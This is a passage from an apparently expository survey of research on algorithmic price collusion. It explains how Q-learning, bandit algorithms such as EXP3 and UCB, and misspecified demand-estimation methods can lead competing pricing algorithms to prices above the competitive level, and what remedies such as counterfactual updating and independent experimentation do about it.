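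With two firms, both need vanishing swap regret, the stricter standard, to ensure that prices come down. Maiti and colleagues construct a market in which one firm meets that standard, the other has only vanishing external regret, and prices stay high. With three or more firms, two swap-regret learners are enough to bring prices down, as long as the others keep their external regret low.

Even vanishing swap regret doesn't determine the price when costs differ. Maiti and colleagues simulated two swap-regret learners with full feedback for ten million rounds, with prices from 0.01 to 1. One firm had no costs. When the other firm's cost was 0.5, the most common market price was close to 0.5. When its cost was 1, the most common price was about 0.8. Raising the zero-cost firm's learning rate lowered this to about 0.7, and raising the other firm's rate increased it to about 0.9. The theory had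 ruled out profits for the high-cost firm, but the price still depended on how fast each firm learned.

### Domination-avoiding learners

Nisan and Zerah's domination-avoiding property is less demanding than vanishing swap regret. They call a price δ-dominated if a single other price has earned more in all but a share δ of past periods. A learner has the property if, for any tolerated error rate, there is some δ above zero such that in the long run it charges δ-dominated prices no more often than that rate.

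Besides fictitious play, the class includes these learners:

- Mean-based learners, which almost never choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly below another's. Exponential weights with a constant learning rate is one of them.
- Exponential weights with a learning rate that declines over time. This version isn't mean-based, because early periods carry more weight than later ones.
- Every learner with vanishing swap regret. None of these is mean-based.
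- Learners that run a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each of a finite number of situations, such as each pair of prices in the previous period.

Two such learners facing logit demand would abandon the pattern of 3 and 30, because repeatedly removing dominated prices leaves only those within two grid steps of the competitive price. A firm earns more at 29 than at 30 whether its rival charges 3 or 30, so each learner drops 30. Once both have dropped it, 2.90 earns more than 3 in every remaining period, so they drop 3 too.

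The definition is less useful when goods are identical. In the cycle of 4, 4, 6 and 10, a price of 10 earns as much as 9.90 in three periods out of four, because both earn nothing. In the fourth period, it earns more than a price of 3.90 would. No price in the cycle loses to any single alternative in nearly every period, so a domination-avoiding learner could follow the cycle forever. A mean-based learner could not, because against this rival a price of 10 earns 1.00 on average and 9.90 earns 1.98. The mean-based property therefore gives stronger protection in the original market.

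### Learning competitive prices from realized profits alone

Nisan and Zerah's list of mean-based learners includes EXP3, which receives only the profit from the price it charged. It works like exponential weights, but it has to estimate the profits from the other prices. Let x(p) be the probability that EXP3 charges p in a given period. If it charges p, it adds profit/x(p) to the running total for p and nothing to the other totals. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

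Dividing by x(p) exactly offsets how seldom the algorithm charges p. If the rival charges r, the average addition to the total for p is

x(p) · π(p, r)/x(p) + (1 − x(p)) · 0 = π(p, r)

This is the amount a learner with full feedback would have added. The formula is the same for every price, however rarely the algorithm charges it.

Plain Q-learning makes no such correction. With β = 0, the average revision to its estimate for p is

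x(p) · α · [π(p, r) − W(p)]

so the speed of learning about a price is proportional to how often the algorithm charges it. These are the unequal relative learning rates behind spontaneous coupling.

In the market with prices of 0.5 and 2, suppose the rival charges 2, and the firm charges 2 with probability 0.95 and 0.5 with probability 0.05. When EXP3 charges 0.5, it earns 1.25, divides that by the probability of 0.05, and adds the result, 25, to the total for 0.5. This happens about once in 20 periods, so on average the total for 0.5 grows by 1.25 per period, while the total for 2 grows by 1. The low price therefore gains 0.25 per period on the high price, just as it would with full feedback.

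Suppose a price war has begun, so the rival charges 0.5 and the firm does too with probability 0.95. EXP3 adds an average of 0.625 for the low price and zero for the high one, so it moves further away from the high price. With α = 0.1, a Q-learner's estimate for the high price falls by an average of only 0.5% per period, compared with 10% under counterfactual updating. This slow decline lets the Q-learner return to charging 2.

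A designer could correct Q-learning in the same way by replacing α with α/x(p). The average revision would then be α · [π(p, r) − W(p)] for every price. But with α = 0.1 and x(p) = 0.05, a single profit would get a weight of 2, and the estimate would overshoot it. To avoid this, α has to be smaller than the lowest probability with which the algorithm charges any price, which makes learning slow.

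*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* also reports experiments with several widely used bandit algorithms besides EXP3, which learn only from realized payoffs. Most of them converged to the competitive equilibrium, including some that are not mean-based, so realized-payoff feedback can't be the whole cause of high prices.

### Does Q-learning collude because of foresight?

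Nisan and Zerah instead argue that Q-learners reach high prices because a Q-learner with memory takes future profit into account. It can learn that a price cut leads to a price war and decide not to cut. A domination-avoiding learner can't give up profit today to earn more later. Nisan and Zerah also argue that memory alone doesn't explain the high prices, because a domination-avoiding learner is still domination-avoiding when it runs a separate copy of itself for each remembered history.

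This explanation can't account for algorithms without foresight, such as those in the original experiments or the greedy Q-learners that charge 2 forever in Banchio and Mantegazza's two-price market. These Q-learners are clearly not domination-avoiding. They keep choosing a price that the other price beats every time, because their estimate for the other price is wrong.

Foresight probably matters for the algorithms Nisan and Zerah had in mind, since Calvano and colleagues got much lower prices when they removed the algorithms' memory or lowered β. Q-learning can therefore fail for two separate reasons, and removing foresight addresses only one.

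### Algorithms that experiment in step

Some bandit algorithms keep prices high even though they never stop exploring. The best known belong to the upper confidence bound (UCB) family. A UCB algorithm scores each price by its average past profit plus a bonus, and always charges the price with the highest score. In the textbook version the bonus is √(2·ln t / n), where t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has charged that price. A price's bonus grows while the algorithm charges other prices, so the algorithm eventually tries that price again.

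This rule is deterministic. If two firms run identical copies in the two-price market and break ties the same way, they charge the same price in every period. Each sees only the profits from matching, so they settle mostly on the high price. The bonus occasionally makes them retry the low price, but always together, so neither learns what undercutting alone would earn. Importance weighting can't help, because the probability of charging any price other than the one the rule selects is zero.

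Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020), in *Frontiers*, study this problem with sellers who run a version of UCB adapted to pricing and ignore their competitors' prices. Suppose a firm sells a − b·p + d·r units when it charges p and its rival charges r. If the two prices have always moved together, the firm's data show sales of a − (b − d)·p. The firm concludes that it loses b − d sales for each unit it raises its price, when it would lose b if it raised its price alone.

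The earlier example with differentiated products had a = 8, b = 3, d = 2 and no costs. If a firm's price has always matched its rival's, the firm estimates that it sells 8 − p at price p. The most profitable price on that demand curve is 4, the monopoly price. If the firms' past prices were unrelated, each would correctly estimate a slope of 3, and the only price at which neither would want to change would be the competitive price of 2. Each firm's data contain its own prices and sales in both cases, and only the correlation between the two firms' prices differs.

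When demand has little noise, Hansen and colleagues find high prices that can reach the joint monopoly level. These high prices disappear when demand is very noisy, probably because the noise gives the two sellers different records, so their experiments are no longer correlated.

The prisoner's dilemma that Douglas and colleagues study can show how much matching this takes. A player who charges the low price against a high one gets 1, and the other player gets 0. If both charge the high price each gets h, and if both charge the low price each gets l, with 1 > h > l > 0. If the rival matches each of the player's actions in a share s of the periods in which the player takes it, the average payoffs that the learner stores are

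high price: s·h

low price: s·l + (1 − s)·1

The high price looks better whenever s is above 1/(1 + h − l). With h = 0.8 and l = 0.3, the players must choose the same price in more than two thirds of the periods. If the rival's choices are unrelated to the player's, the low price always has the higher average payoff.

Persistent random exploration prevents collusion in the long run, while identical deterministic algorithms such as UCB always collude. Douglas and colleagues find that if random exploration fades out over time, collusion happens in some runs and not in others, depending on which actions happened to coincide early on. In a market without rivals, fading exploration and UCB are both optimal in the long run, whereas permanent random exploration wastes money. A firm that chooses its algorithm by long-run performance in such a market will therefore choose one that can collude.

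In the experiments of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, prices rose above the competitive level only when all sellers used the same version of certain algorithms, including UCB. Even then, the effect disappeared as the number of sellers grew.

### Keeping the estimates for unused prices correct

For algorithms without foresight, collusion seems to depend on whether they correctly estimate what their unused prices would earn against the rival's actual prices. Greedy Q-learners don't, because they don't update the estimates for unused prices. UCB learners that move in step update them, but with profits from periods in which the rival made the same move. EXP3 keeps the estimates correct on average by weighting the results of independent random trials correctly, and counterfactual updating keeps them correct by calculating what each unused price would have earned.

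Correct estimates lower prices only if the algorithm acts on them. The learners that follow a fixed schedule would stick to it even if full feedback gave them exact estimates of what undercutting would earn. But someone has to design such a learner deliberately, whereas wrong estimates can arise in any firm that installs a simple learning program and leaves it alone.

More information is therefore one way to get correct estimates, and its main advantage is speed. Suppose EXP3 has 100 prices to choose from and chooses at random in a tenth of all periods. About once every 1,000 periods, it charges a given price that it otherwise avoids, and it multiplies the resulting profit by 1,000. If the firm changes its price once a day, it observes the profit from that price about once every two years and nine months.

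## What happens when the algorithm remembers past prices and values future profit?

Counterfactual updating leads algorithms with memory to competitive prices if they ignore future profit (β = 0). In some markets, it does the same for memoryless algorithms with any β. These results don't extend to algorithms that both remember past prices and value future profit. The price such an algorithm sets affects its current profit and also becomes part of the history to which its rival responds in the next period. A firm that knows demand and its rival's current price can calculate what another price would have earned now, but it can't observe how the rival would have responded later, because it didn't charge that price.

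Suppose the algorithm remembers both firms' prices from the previous period, so its table has one row for each pair of prices. Let s be the current row and r the rival's price. Counterfactual updating revises every estimate in that row:

W(p|s) ← α·[π(p, r) + β·M(p, r)] + (1−α)·W(p|s)

M(p, r) is the highest estimate in the row that the algorithm would use next period if it charged p now. The algorithm calculates π(p, r) from its model of demand, but it takes M(p, r) from its table. It revises that row only in periods right after the firm charges p and its rival charges r. If the firm never charges p against r, M(p, r) keeps its old value.

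### How an old estimate can hold up a high price

Asker and colleagues study the consequences in a market with two prices, where the algorithm has four rows. We can illustrate them using the earlier market with prices of 0.5 and 2, setting β to 0.95. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. A firm that charges 0.5 while its rival charges 2 earns 1.25.

If both firms charge 2 forever, each firm's estimate for charging 2 settles at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Its estimate for undercutting settles at 1.25 + 0.95·M, where M is the highest estimate in the row that follows a price cut. The firm therefore keeps charging 2 as long as M is below 19.74. Counterfactual updating uses the correct profit from undercutting, 1.25, in every period, but it doesn't change M while both firms charge 2.

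The correct value of M depends on how the rival would respond to a price cut. If the rival responded by charging 0.5 forever, M would be 12.5 and undercutting would be worth 13.1, so the firm would be right to stay at 2. If the rival kept charging 2, M would be 25 and the firm should undercut in every period. If the table's estimate of M is 15, perhaps because of a price war early in learning, the firm estimates that undercutting is worth 15.5 and stays at 2 in both cases. Since it never undercuts, it doesn't find out how the rival would respond.

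From the outside, this can look like a trigger strategy, in which firms charge a high price until one of them undercuts and then compete. Suppose an experimenter forces firm A to charge 0.5 for one period. If 0.5 has the highest estimate in firm B's row for that event, B cuts its price too, and if 0.5 also has the highest estimate in the rows that follow, both firms keep charging it. But the highest estimate in B's row could just as well be for 2, and then B doesn't punish the cut. In either case, both firms would have charged 2 before the experiment. The high price depends on each firm's estimate of the future, which doesn't have to match how its rival would actually respond.

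### Restricted experience-based equilibrium

Rest points of this kind satisfy the conditions of a restricted experience-based equilibrium, another concept from Fershtman and Pakes. An ordinary experience-based equilibrium requires a firm's estimates to be correct only for the actions it takes. The restricted version also requires correct estimates for other actions that lead to states the firms keep visiting.

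At a rest point with constant prices, the firms visit only one state, and any other price moves them out of it. The extra requirement therefore doesn't limit what a firm may believe will happen after a price cut. These beliefs don't matter when β = 0, but when β is above 0 they can sustain many prices that aren't Nash equilibria of the one-period game.

A stronger condition, boundary consistency, also restricts estimates of what happens after the firms leave the states they usually visit. Asker and colleagues point out that a pricing algorithm won't satisfy this condition naturally. The designer would have to add a separate routine to check it.

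### The simulations with β = 0.95

Asker and colleagues simulated this case in the Bertrand market with identical goods. The algorithms remembered both firms' last prices and chose from 25 prices instead of 100. Even with 25 prices, each firm has 625 rows and 15,625 estimates. On this coarser grid, the competitive prices are 2.09 and 2.51, and the monopoly price is still 10. The starting estimates were between 200 and 210, above the 160 that a firm would be worth if it earned the whole monopoly profit forever. The table shows median final prices over 100 runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

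| | Counterfactual updating | Realized-payoff updating |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 6.25 (5.01–8.34) | 10.00 (8.34–10.00) |
| Two firms with random exploration | 4.59 (4.17–6.67) | 9.58 (6.25–10.00) |
| Three firms | 3.34 (2.51–5.84) | 9.17 (5.42–10.00) |

Counterfactual updating no longer produces competitive prices. With two firms, even the lowest of the 100 final prices is about twice the highest competitive price, and the median corresponds to 0.50 on the profit index. Prices are still much lower than with realized-payoff updating, where the median is the monopoly price. One likely reason is that fewer of the algorithm's estimates can be wrong under counterfactual updating. Two firms that both charge 10 earn 4 each, and either could earn 7.58 by lowering its price one step. Counterfactual updating includes that gain of 3.58 in every revision, so only a pessimistic estimate of future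 profit can keep the price at 10. With realized-payoff updating, the firm can also underestimate the immediate gain.

Learning takes far longer than in the original experiments. Prices stabilized after about 750,000 periods with counterfactual updating and about 4 million with realized-payoff updating. At 30 seconds per period, these take almost nine months and almost four years, respectively.

When β = 0, random exploration is redundant for a counterfactual learner, because its updates already use what every price would have earned. When the algorithm remembers past prices and values future profit, exploration is useful because it takes the firms into rows they would otherwise never visit and reveals how the rival reacts there. The algorithms explored during the first 10 million periods, at a rate that implies about 237,000 random choices per firm. This lowered the counterfactual median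 from 6.25 to 4.59 but the realized-payoff median only from 10 to 9.58. Even if the random choices had been spread evenly over the table, each estimate would have received only about 15 of them, and rows for unusual pairs of prices receive far fewer.

A third firm helps more, but mainly under counterfactual updating, where the median is 3.34, an index of only 0.11. Under realized-payoff updating, the median is still 9.17. Without memory or foresight, a third firm brought that median down to 2.84 on the finer price grid. Much of the protection a third firm provides therefore seems to disappear once realized-payoff algorithms remember past prices and value future profit.

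### How much of the price increase needs punishment?

Asker and colleagues also ran realized-payoff algorithms on the 25-price grid without foresight (β = 0). The median price was 8.34 without memory and 8.75, one grid step higher, with it. These prices are 78% and 83% of the way from 2.51 to the monopoly price, even though algorithms with β = 0 can't be deterred by the threat of future losses. Asker and colleagues conclude that much of the price increase would exist even if the algorithms couldn't imitate a punishment scheme.

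That is correct, but it doesn't divide the final price of 10 into a part due to errors and a part due to punishment. The threat of retaliation might have been enough to raise the price to 10, even though lock-in alone would have raised it most of the way. The last increase, from 8.75 to 10, isn't necessarily due to punishment either, because a higher β also changes realized-payoff learning in other ways.

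With counterfactual updating, the algorithms would settle at a competitive price if they placed no weight on future profit (β = 0), so the whole price increase to 6.25 depends on their estimates of the future. It remains unclear how often those estimates reflect a real threat.

A forced price cut can test whether the algorithms punish undercutting. Asker and colleagues show two examples, both with realized-payoff updating and β = 0.95. Both firms were charging 10 when firm 1 was made to drop its price by one step. Learning was switched off, so both firms followed the strategies in their tables. Firm 2's price jumped around for 20 to 30 periods, then settled at a constant price in one run and into a regular cycle in the other. Neither response looks like a well-organized punishment, though two runs aren't much evidence.

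Calvano and colleagues found a much clearer pattern in their 2020 experiments, which also used one period of memory and β = 0.95. When they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, its rival responded by cutting its own price, and both firms then gradually returned to the old price. This punishment was milder than a permanent return to competition, but it usually made the initial cut unprofitable.

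The most likely reason is again exploration. In the runs Asker and colleagues tested, the algorithms never chose prices at random, so they had little recent experience of the states that follow an isolated price cut. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms explored heavily in a market with only 225 pairs of prices, so each saw many unexpected price cuts and could learn how to respond to them.

This also helps explain why prices fell so far when Calvano and colleagues removed memory or lowered β. When algorithms explore extensively and exploration eventually fades, errors about current profit seem to contribute little, and most of the price increase depends on foresight. *Learned Collusion* (2023) similarly argues that memoryless payoff estimates are ineffective in supporting collusion in Calvano and colleagues' experiments once exploration dies out. The share of the price increase due to punishment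 therefore varies. It seems to be small for greedy algorithms and large for algorithms that have explored a great deal.

### Which outcomes can learners with memory sustain?

The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs in a repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the minimum its rivals could force on it. In the original Bertrand market, a rival can hold a firm to zero profit by pricing below cost. Sufficiently patient firms can therefore sustain almost any division of profit that gives both a positive profit in equilibrium, from near-competitive profits to the monopoly profit.

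Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a version of this for Q-learners that remember a finite number of periods and use realized-payoff updating. They start from strict equilibria, where any player who alone changes strategy ends up worse off. In each equilibrium, the players follow a path of play that yields the target payoffs, and any departure from it leads to a punishment phase. If the algorithms' initial estimates are close enough to those of the equilibrium, and the algorithms revise them in small enough steps, then with high probability they keep playing the equilibrium forever.

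The theorem is about whether collusion lasts once the algorithms are close to it. It doesn't show that they will find it, because the starting tables must already contain something close to the high price and the punishment. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave open how large this set of starting tables is. Their conclusion that algorithmic collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning" goes further than their proof. *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a different learning model. In a class of games called potential games, players with enough memory and patience who make few enough mistakes have some chance of learning strategies that yield almost any such payoffs.

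Switching to counterfactual updating wouldn't remove these equilibria. In the two-price example, if a rival would retaliate forever, undercutting it is worth less than staying at 2. When an estimate is already correct, recalculating it from the correct current profit and M gives the same number, so the table doesn't change and both firms keep charging 2.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show how algorithms can get from competition to collusion. Their learners remember one period. In their experiments they play the contribution game with g = 1.8, where each player gets 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3.8. The discount factor is 0.6. Both players use the same table, and at first they defect whatever happened before. Without exploration, learning has three phases:

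1. Both players defect in every period. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls toward 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. If the estimate for cooperating in that state starts at 6, it eventually becomes the higher one.
2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls toward 6.5. If the estimate for cooperating in that state starts at 8, it becomes the higher one.
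3. They cooperate in every period, and the estimate for doing so rises toward 9.

The resulting strategy, called Pavlov or "win-stay, lose-shift", is to cooperate if both players made the same choice last time and to defect otherwise. This deters defection because a lone defector gains 0.2 at once but loses 1.6 (0.96 after discounting) in the next period, when both players defect before cooperation resumes.

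This punishment is left over from the players' starting estimates, not learned from experience. Without exploration, two players with the same table always make the same choice, so they never visit the states that follow a lone defection. They would defect in those states only because they started out defecting in every state. The outcome still satisfies the strict definition of genuine collusion.

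The result holds only if the starting estimates are in the right range. In this example, the estimate for cooperating must start between 5 and 6.5 after mutual defection and between 6.5 and 9 after mutual cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to players that rarely explore, but at an exploration rate of 0.2 none of their simulated players learned to cooperate. They regard the shared table as the main limitation, since real competitors would each have their own. In a setting closer to pricing, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for Q-learning firms with one period of memory to consistently choose prices above the competitive level.

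What an algorithm remembers can matter as much as whether it remembers anything. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) studies two firms that choose quantities and see a partly random market price. Their algorithms gradually adjust quantities toward whatever currently looks most profitable and keep experimenting with small changes. Possnig proves that the algorithms can settle only at stable equilibria, which the firms return to after a small disturbance.

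Possnig compares two kinds of memory that each store a single bit:

- **Last price.** The bit records whether the last price was above or below a cutoff. The firms can then learn the competitive quantities, provided those are stable without memory.
- **Switching.** A low price flips the bit and a high price leaves it alone. In some markets with patient firms, the competitive quantities are then unstable, because a firm's best reply to a small change by its rival is larger than the change itself.

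Under the switching rule, the firms may instead learn a collusive equilibrium in which they produce little when the bit has one value and a lot when it has the other. High output is the punishment, and it also ends the punishment, because it pushes the price down and flips the bit back.

These results hold even when the algorithms' profit estimates are correct. Possnig assumes that estimates of current and future profit converge to the correct values, and his analysis also covers firms that know those values exactly. Such firms can still learn to collude, even though they have more information than counterfactual updating could give them. Possnig (2026), in *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, extends the approach to price competition. The paper derives the conditions under which firms learn the Nash equilibrium of a repeated Bertrand game, and these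 conditions again depend on both the market and what the algorithms observe.

Memory can reverse the long-run prediction. Xu and Zhao proved that for memoryless Q-learners with rare exploration, only the competitive price is stochastically stable. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) gives conditions under which other learning rules, in repeated quantity competition, make every stochastically stable outcome collusive. If the firms are identical, their profits approach the monopoly level. The two results differ in learning rule as well as memory, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the competitive long-run result doesn't carry over to firms that can respond to each other's past choices.

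### Does it matter whether the punishment is real?

Bertrand and colleagues consider collusion backed by retaliation stronger because it survives one firm's attempts to undercut the others. Douglas and colleagues describe the high prices that memoryless learners reach as only "seemingly collusive".

Buyers pay the high price whether it rests on a real threat or on an outdated value in the algorithm's table, and a test based on regret doesn't distinguish the two cases. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, treat vanishing swap regret as the mark of an algorithm that doesn't collude. Two firms that charge 6.25 forever earn 2.13 each per period, but either would have earned 3.84 per period by charging 5.84 while the other stayed at 6.25. They therefore fail the test in both cases.

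The right remedy depends on why the firm doesn't undercut its rival. If it underestimates the immediate profit from undercutting, counterfactual updating corrects the mistake. If it wrongly expects retaliation, exploration can help, because the firm has to try a price cut to learn how its rival responds. But if the rival really would retaliate, undercutting is unprofitable and better estimates won't lower prices. Lowering them requires changing what the algorithm remembers or what it tries to maximize.

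Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, add a penalty to the Q-learner's reward during training and prove that it eliminates rest points that depend on threats of punishment. In their simulations, the penalty substantially reduced collusion in both price and quantity competition. Threats therefore probably sustained much of the price increase among those learners, unlike among the greedy algorithms with β = 0.

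## What happens when the counterfactuals are inaccurate?

In many real markets a firm doesn't know its rival's price or the demand function exactly, so it has to estimate what it would have earned at other prices. Some errors in these estimates do little harm, while others can raise prices to the level a cartel would choose.

### Assuming only that demand slopes down

Asker and colleagues tested an algorithm that receives the firm's cost and the number of units the firm just sold, but not the rival's price. Its only assumption about demand is that a higher price never increases the number of units sold.

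This assumption limits what every other price could have earned. Suppose the firm sold d units and each unit costs c. A higher price p would have sold at most d units, so it would have earned at most (p − c)·d. A lower price that still covers cost would have sold at least d units and earned at least (p − c)·d. After each period the algorithm revises its estimate for the price it charged as usual, and then checks the others against these limits:

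- If its estimate for a higher price is above (p − c)·d, it lowers the estimate toward that number.
- If its estimate for a lower price is below (p − c)·d, it raises the estimate toward that number.
- It leaves all other estimates alone.

For prices below cost the two limits swap, because selling more units then means a larger loss.

Suppose all estimates start at 15 in the earlier example, where A charges 7, B charges 8, cost is 2 and α is 0.1. A sells one unit, so a price of 9 could have earned at most 7, and A lowers its estimate for 9 to 14.2. Exact counterfactual updating would have lowered it to 13.5, because 9 would have sold nothing. A leaves its estimate for 6 unchanged, because it is already above 4, the minimum that price would have earned. B sold nothing at 8 and correctly infers that 9 would also have sold nothing, so it lowers its estimates for 8 and 9 to 13.5. It learns nothing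 about prices below 8.

This crude rule works surprisingly well. With identical goods, two firms and β = 0, all 100 runs ended at prices between 2.03 and 3.84, below the median of 4.15 after more than 4,000 random trials per firm. The algorithms also settled at least ten times faster than with realized-payoff updating.

High prices can still be rest points under this rule. Two firms that share the market at 8.89 sell half a unit each and earn 3.45. Each can correctly infer that 8.79 would have earned at least 3.40, but that is less than 3.45, so it gives the firm no reason to undercut. However, the rule makes such prices hard to reach. Whenever a firm fails to make a sale, it also lowers its estimates for all higher prices, so the estimates for high prices fall early and both firms rarely charge the same high price.

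The protection is weaker in other markets. With logit demand, the median price was 2.89, compared with a competitive price of 2.53 and a median of 8.59 under realized-payoff updating. But a quarter of the runs ended at 3.59 or above, and the highest price was 9.60. When the algorithms remembered the last prices and β was 0.95, the median was 7.50, compared with 6.25 under exact counterfactual updating and 10 under realized-payoff updating. That is still a larger reduction than the one from adding a third firm, which lowered the realized-payoff median only to 9.17.

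### Demand models that omit the rival

A firm can also fit a demand curve to its own records. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) describes this as common practice. The firm estimates how its sales respond to its price, charges the price with the highest predicted profit, and repeats both steps as new data arrive. The curve predicts sales at every price, including prices the firm has never charged, but it often leaves out competitors' prices.

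A market that Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulate shows the effect of this omission. Two firms have no costs, and a firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells

2.5 − p + 0.4r

units on average. The best reply to r is (2.5 + 0.4r)/2, which makes the competitive price 1.5625. Joint profit is highest at about 2.083.

Suppose each firm fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. As with the UCB sellers that Hansen and colleagues studied, the result depends on whether the two firms' prices moved together. If the prices varied independently, each firm correctly estimates a slope of −1 and charges the best reply to its rival's average price, so prices converge to 1.5625.

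If the prices moved one for one, each firm's recorded sales are 2.5 − 0.6p. The price that maximizes predicted profit is then 2.5/(2 × 0.6) = 2.083, which is the joint-profit price.

Most cases lie in between. Let k be the average change in the rival's price that accompanied an increase of 1 in the firm's own price. The estimated slope is then −(1 − 0.4k), and two firms with the same k can settle only at

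p = 2.5/(1.6 − 0.4k)

| k | Estimated slope | Price at which both firms settle | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.4 | 1.25 | 2.19 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.79 | 2.55 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.08 | 2.60 |

A firm would have trouble noticing the error, because its model correctly predicts that it will sell 1.25 units at its current price of 2.083. To discover the mistake, it would have to change its price while the rival's stayed the same. At a price of 1.67, the model predicts sales of 1.5 units, but the firm would sell 1.67 units and raise its profit from 2.60 to 2.78.

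### How prices come to move together

Researchers in revenue management had conjectured that a model that omits rivals might still capture competition, because its data come from a competitive market. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examines this idea for two sellers who repeatedly fit such models to their own data. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate demand, prices can converge to the competitive price, to the price that maximizes joint profit, or to many other limits that depend on the initial conditions.

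For each target price, Cooper and colleagues construct a three-period history without demand noise after which the sellers stay at the target. Baek and colleagues object that this construction shows which prices can persist, but not which ones a market would reach.

Baek and colleagues start from a less contrived history. Identical firms with linear demand first charge random prices, each drawn independently around the firm's own average. They then stop experimenting and charge the prices implied by their fitted lines. The early prices are unrelated, so k starts at zero and one might expect competitive prices.

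In the example above, suppose both firms begin by independently varying their prices slightly around 1.20. Each finds the correct slope and calculates a best price of about 1.49, so they raise their prices by 0.29 together. Each loses only 0.17 units because its rival raised its price too. As these joint increases accumulate, they outweigh the initial independent variations. The estimated slope then approaches −0.6, and prices rise toward 2.083.

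Baek and colleagues prove what happens when all firms start around the same average price, the initial variation is very small, and the process runs for a long time:

- If the firms start below the competitive price, they end at the joint-profit price.
- If they start between the competitive and joint-profit prices, they end where they started.
- If they start above the joint-profit price, they come down to it.

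Firms that start too low end up with higher prices than firms that start near the competitive level. In the middle case, both firms start at 1.80 and first cut their prices toward 1.61, but the joint cut makes demand look less sensitive to price. Once k reaches about 0.53, a price of 1.80 looks optimal, and they return to it.

Prices can end above the competitive level even if the firms start at different prices. This happens whenever every firm's average starting price is above its best reply to the others' averages, or every firm's is below. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of average starting prices meet this condition. The more the firms' prices vary independently at the start, the closer the outcome is to the competitive price, because joint moves then take longer to dominate the data.

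Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 representative rental homes in Boston, using demand estimates from the actual market. They treated each home as a separate firm and current rents as the competitive level. Rents ended above that level for most starting points, and in the cases they tracked over time, the increase appeared within five periods. A cartel would charge about 25% more than current rents.

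These simulations don't show that ordinary landlords would reach such rents. The landlords' starting rents varied randomly and independently, but on average they were all too high or too low by the same percentage, which makes them more likely to move together. When the starting average was close to the competitive level, rents stayed close to it. Larger differences between landlords weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

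Prices can also move together for other reasons. According to Baek and colleagues, Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) derive a stability condition under which two firms with such models converge to the competitive price, and find that prices can rise above that level if the firms' experiments are correlated or one algorithm responds faster than the other.

### Fading and persistent experiments

In Wu and Zeevi's model, sales are partly random, and each firm keeps experimenting by adding an independent random amount to its calculated price in every period. Wu and Zeevi call a firm oblivious if its demand model omits rivals' prices and informed if the model includes them.

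If oblivious firms let their experiments fade, the outcome is unpredictable. Wu and Zeevi simulated the example market for 10,000 periods with a fading schedule that is standard for a single seller. One run ended near the competitive price, one near the joint-profit price, and one in between.

They prove that, for a wide range of fading schedules, each firm's average price converges, but the limit can differ from run to run. The experiments can be large enough for random variation in sales to average out, yet too small to remove the correlation between the firms' prices. The value of k, and therefore the final price, then depends on chance events in that run.

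When both firms reduced their experimentation at the same rate, prices ended above the competitive level in most simulated runs. When one firm reduced it much more slowly than the other, prices clustered near the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi conclude that high prices are fragile, since firms are unlikely to match their rates without explicit coordination. That seems too optimistic, because two firms could buy the same program and keep its default settings.

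Unequal experimentation helps the firm that experiments more. If A's price varies far more than B's, B's price changes barely affect A's records, and A estimates the slope correctly. B can misestimate the slope, because a small change in its own price may coincide with a large change in A's. Wu and Zeevi prove that A learns to charge the best reply to B's average price, while B generally keeps mispricing.

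They argue that each firm will therefore try to experiment more than the other, until neither lets its experiments fade. But they measure performance by regret, which holds the rival's prices fixed. The incentive is less clear when performance is measured by profit. Two firms at the joint-profit price earn 2.60 each, and a firm that learned the correct slope would probably start a decline toward 2.44.

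If the experiments never fade, oblivious firms reach the competitive price, apart from the random amounts they keep adding to it. Independent variation then grows as fast as the price history, so k goes to zero. The proof requires the experiments to be strong relative to the effect of the omitted rivals. This condition is probably stricter than necessary, since prices also converged in 18 simulated markets that violated it by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. In the example, adding a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3 every period would cost each firm about 1% of its competitive profit.

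Informed firms avoid this permanent cost because they can learn the correct slope while phasing out their experiments, and their prices converge to the competitive level. They must also forecast the rival's next price, which Wu and Zeevi do by averaging its past prices. Under somewhat stricter conditions, prices also become competitive in markets that mix informed firms with oblivious firms that keep experimenting.

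### Which errors raise prices?

The outcome in these models depends most on whether a firm underestimates how many customers it would gain by cutting its price alone. In the linear example, suppose each firm estimates that raising its price by 1 would reduce its sales by b units, when the correct number is 1. If the firms' models fit their average sales, they settle at a price of 2.5/(0.6 + b). An estimate that is 10% too low leads to a price of 1.67, which is only about 7% above the competitive price but gives the firms 36% of the extra profit a cartel would earn. An estimate that is 10% too high lowers the price to 1.47.

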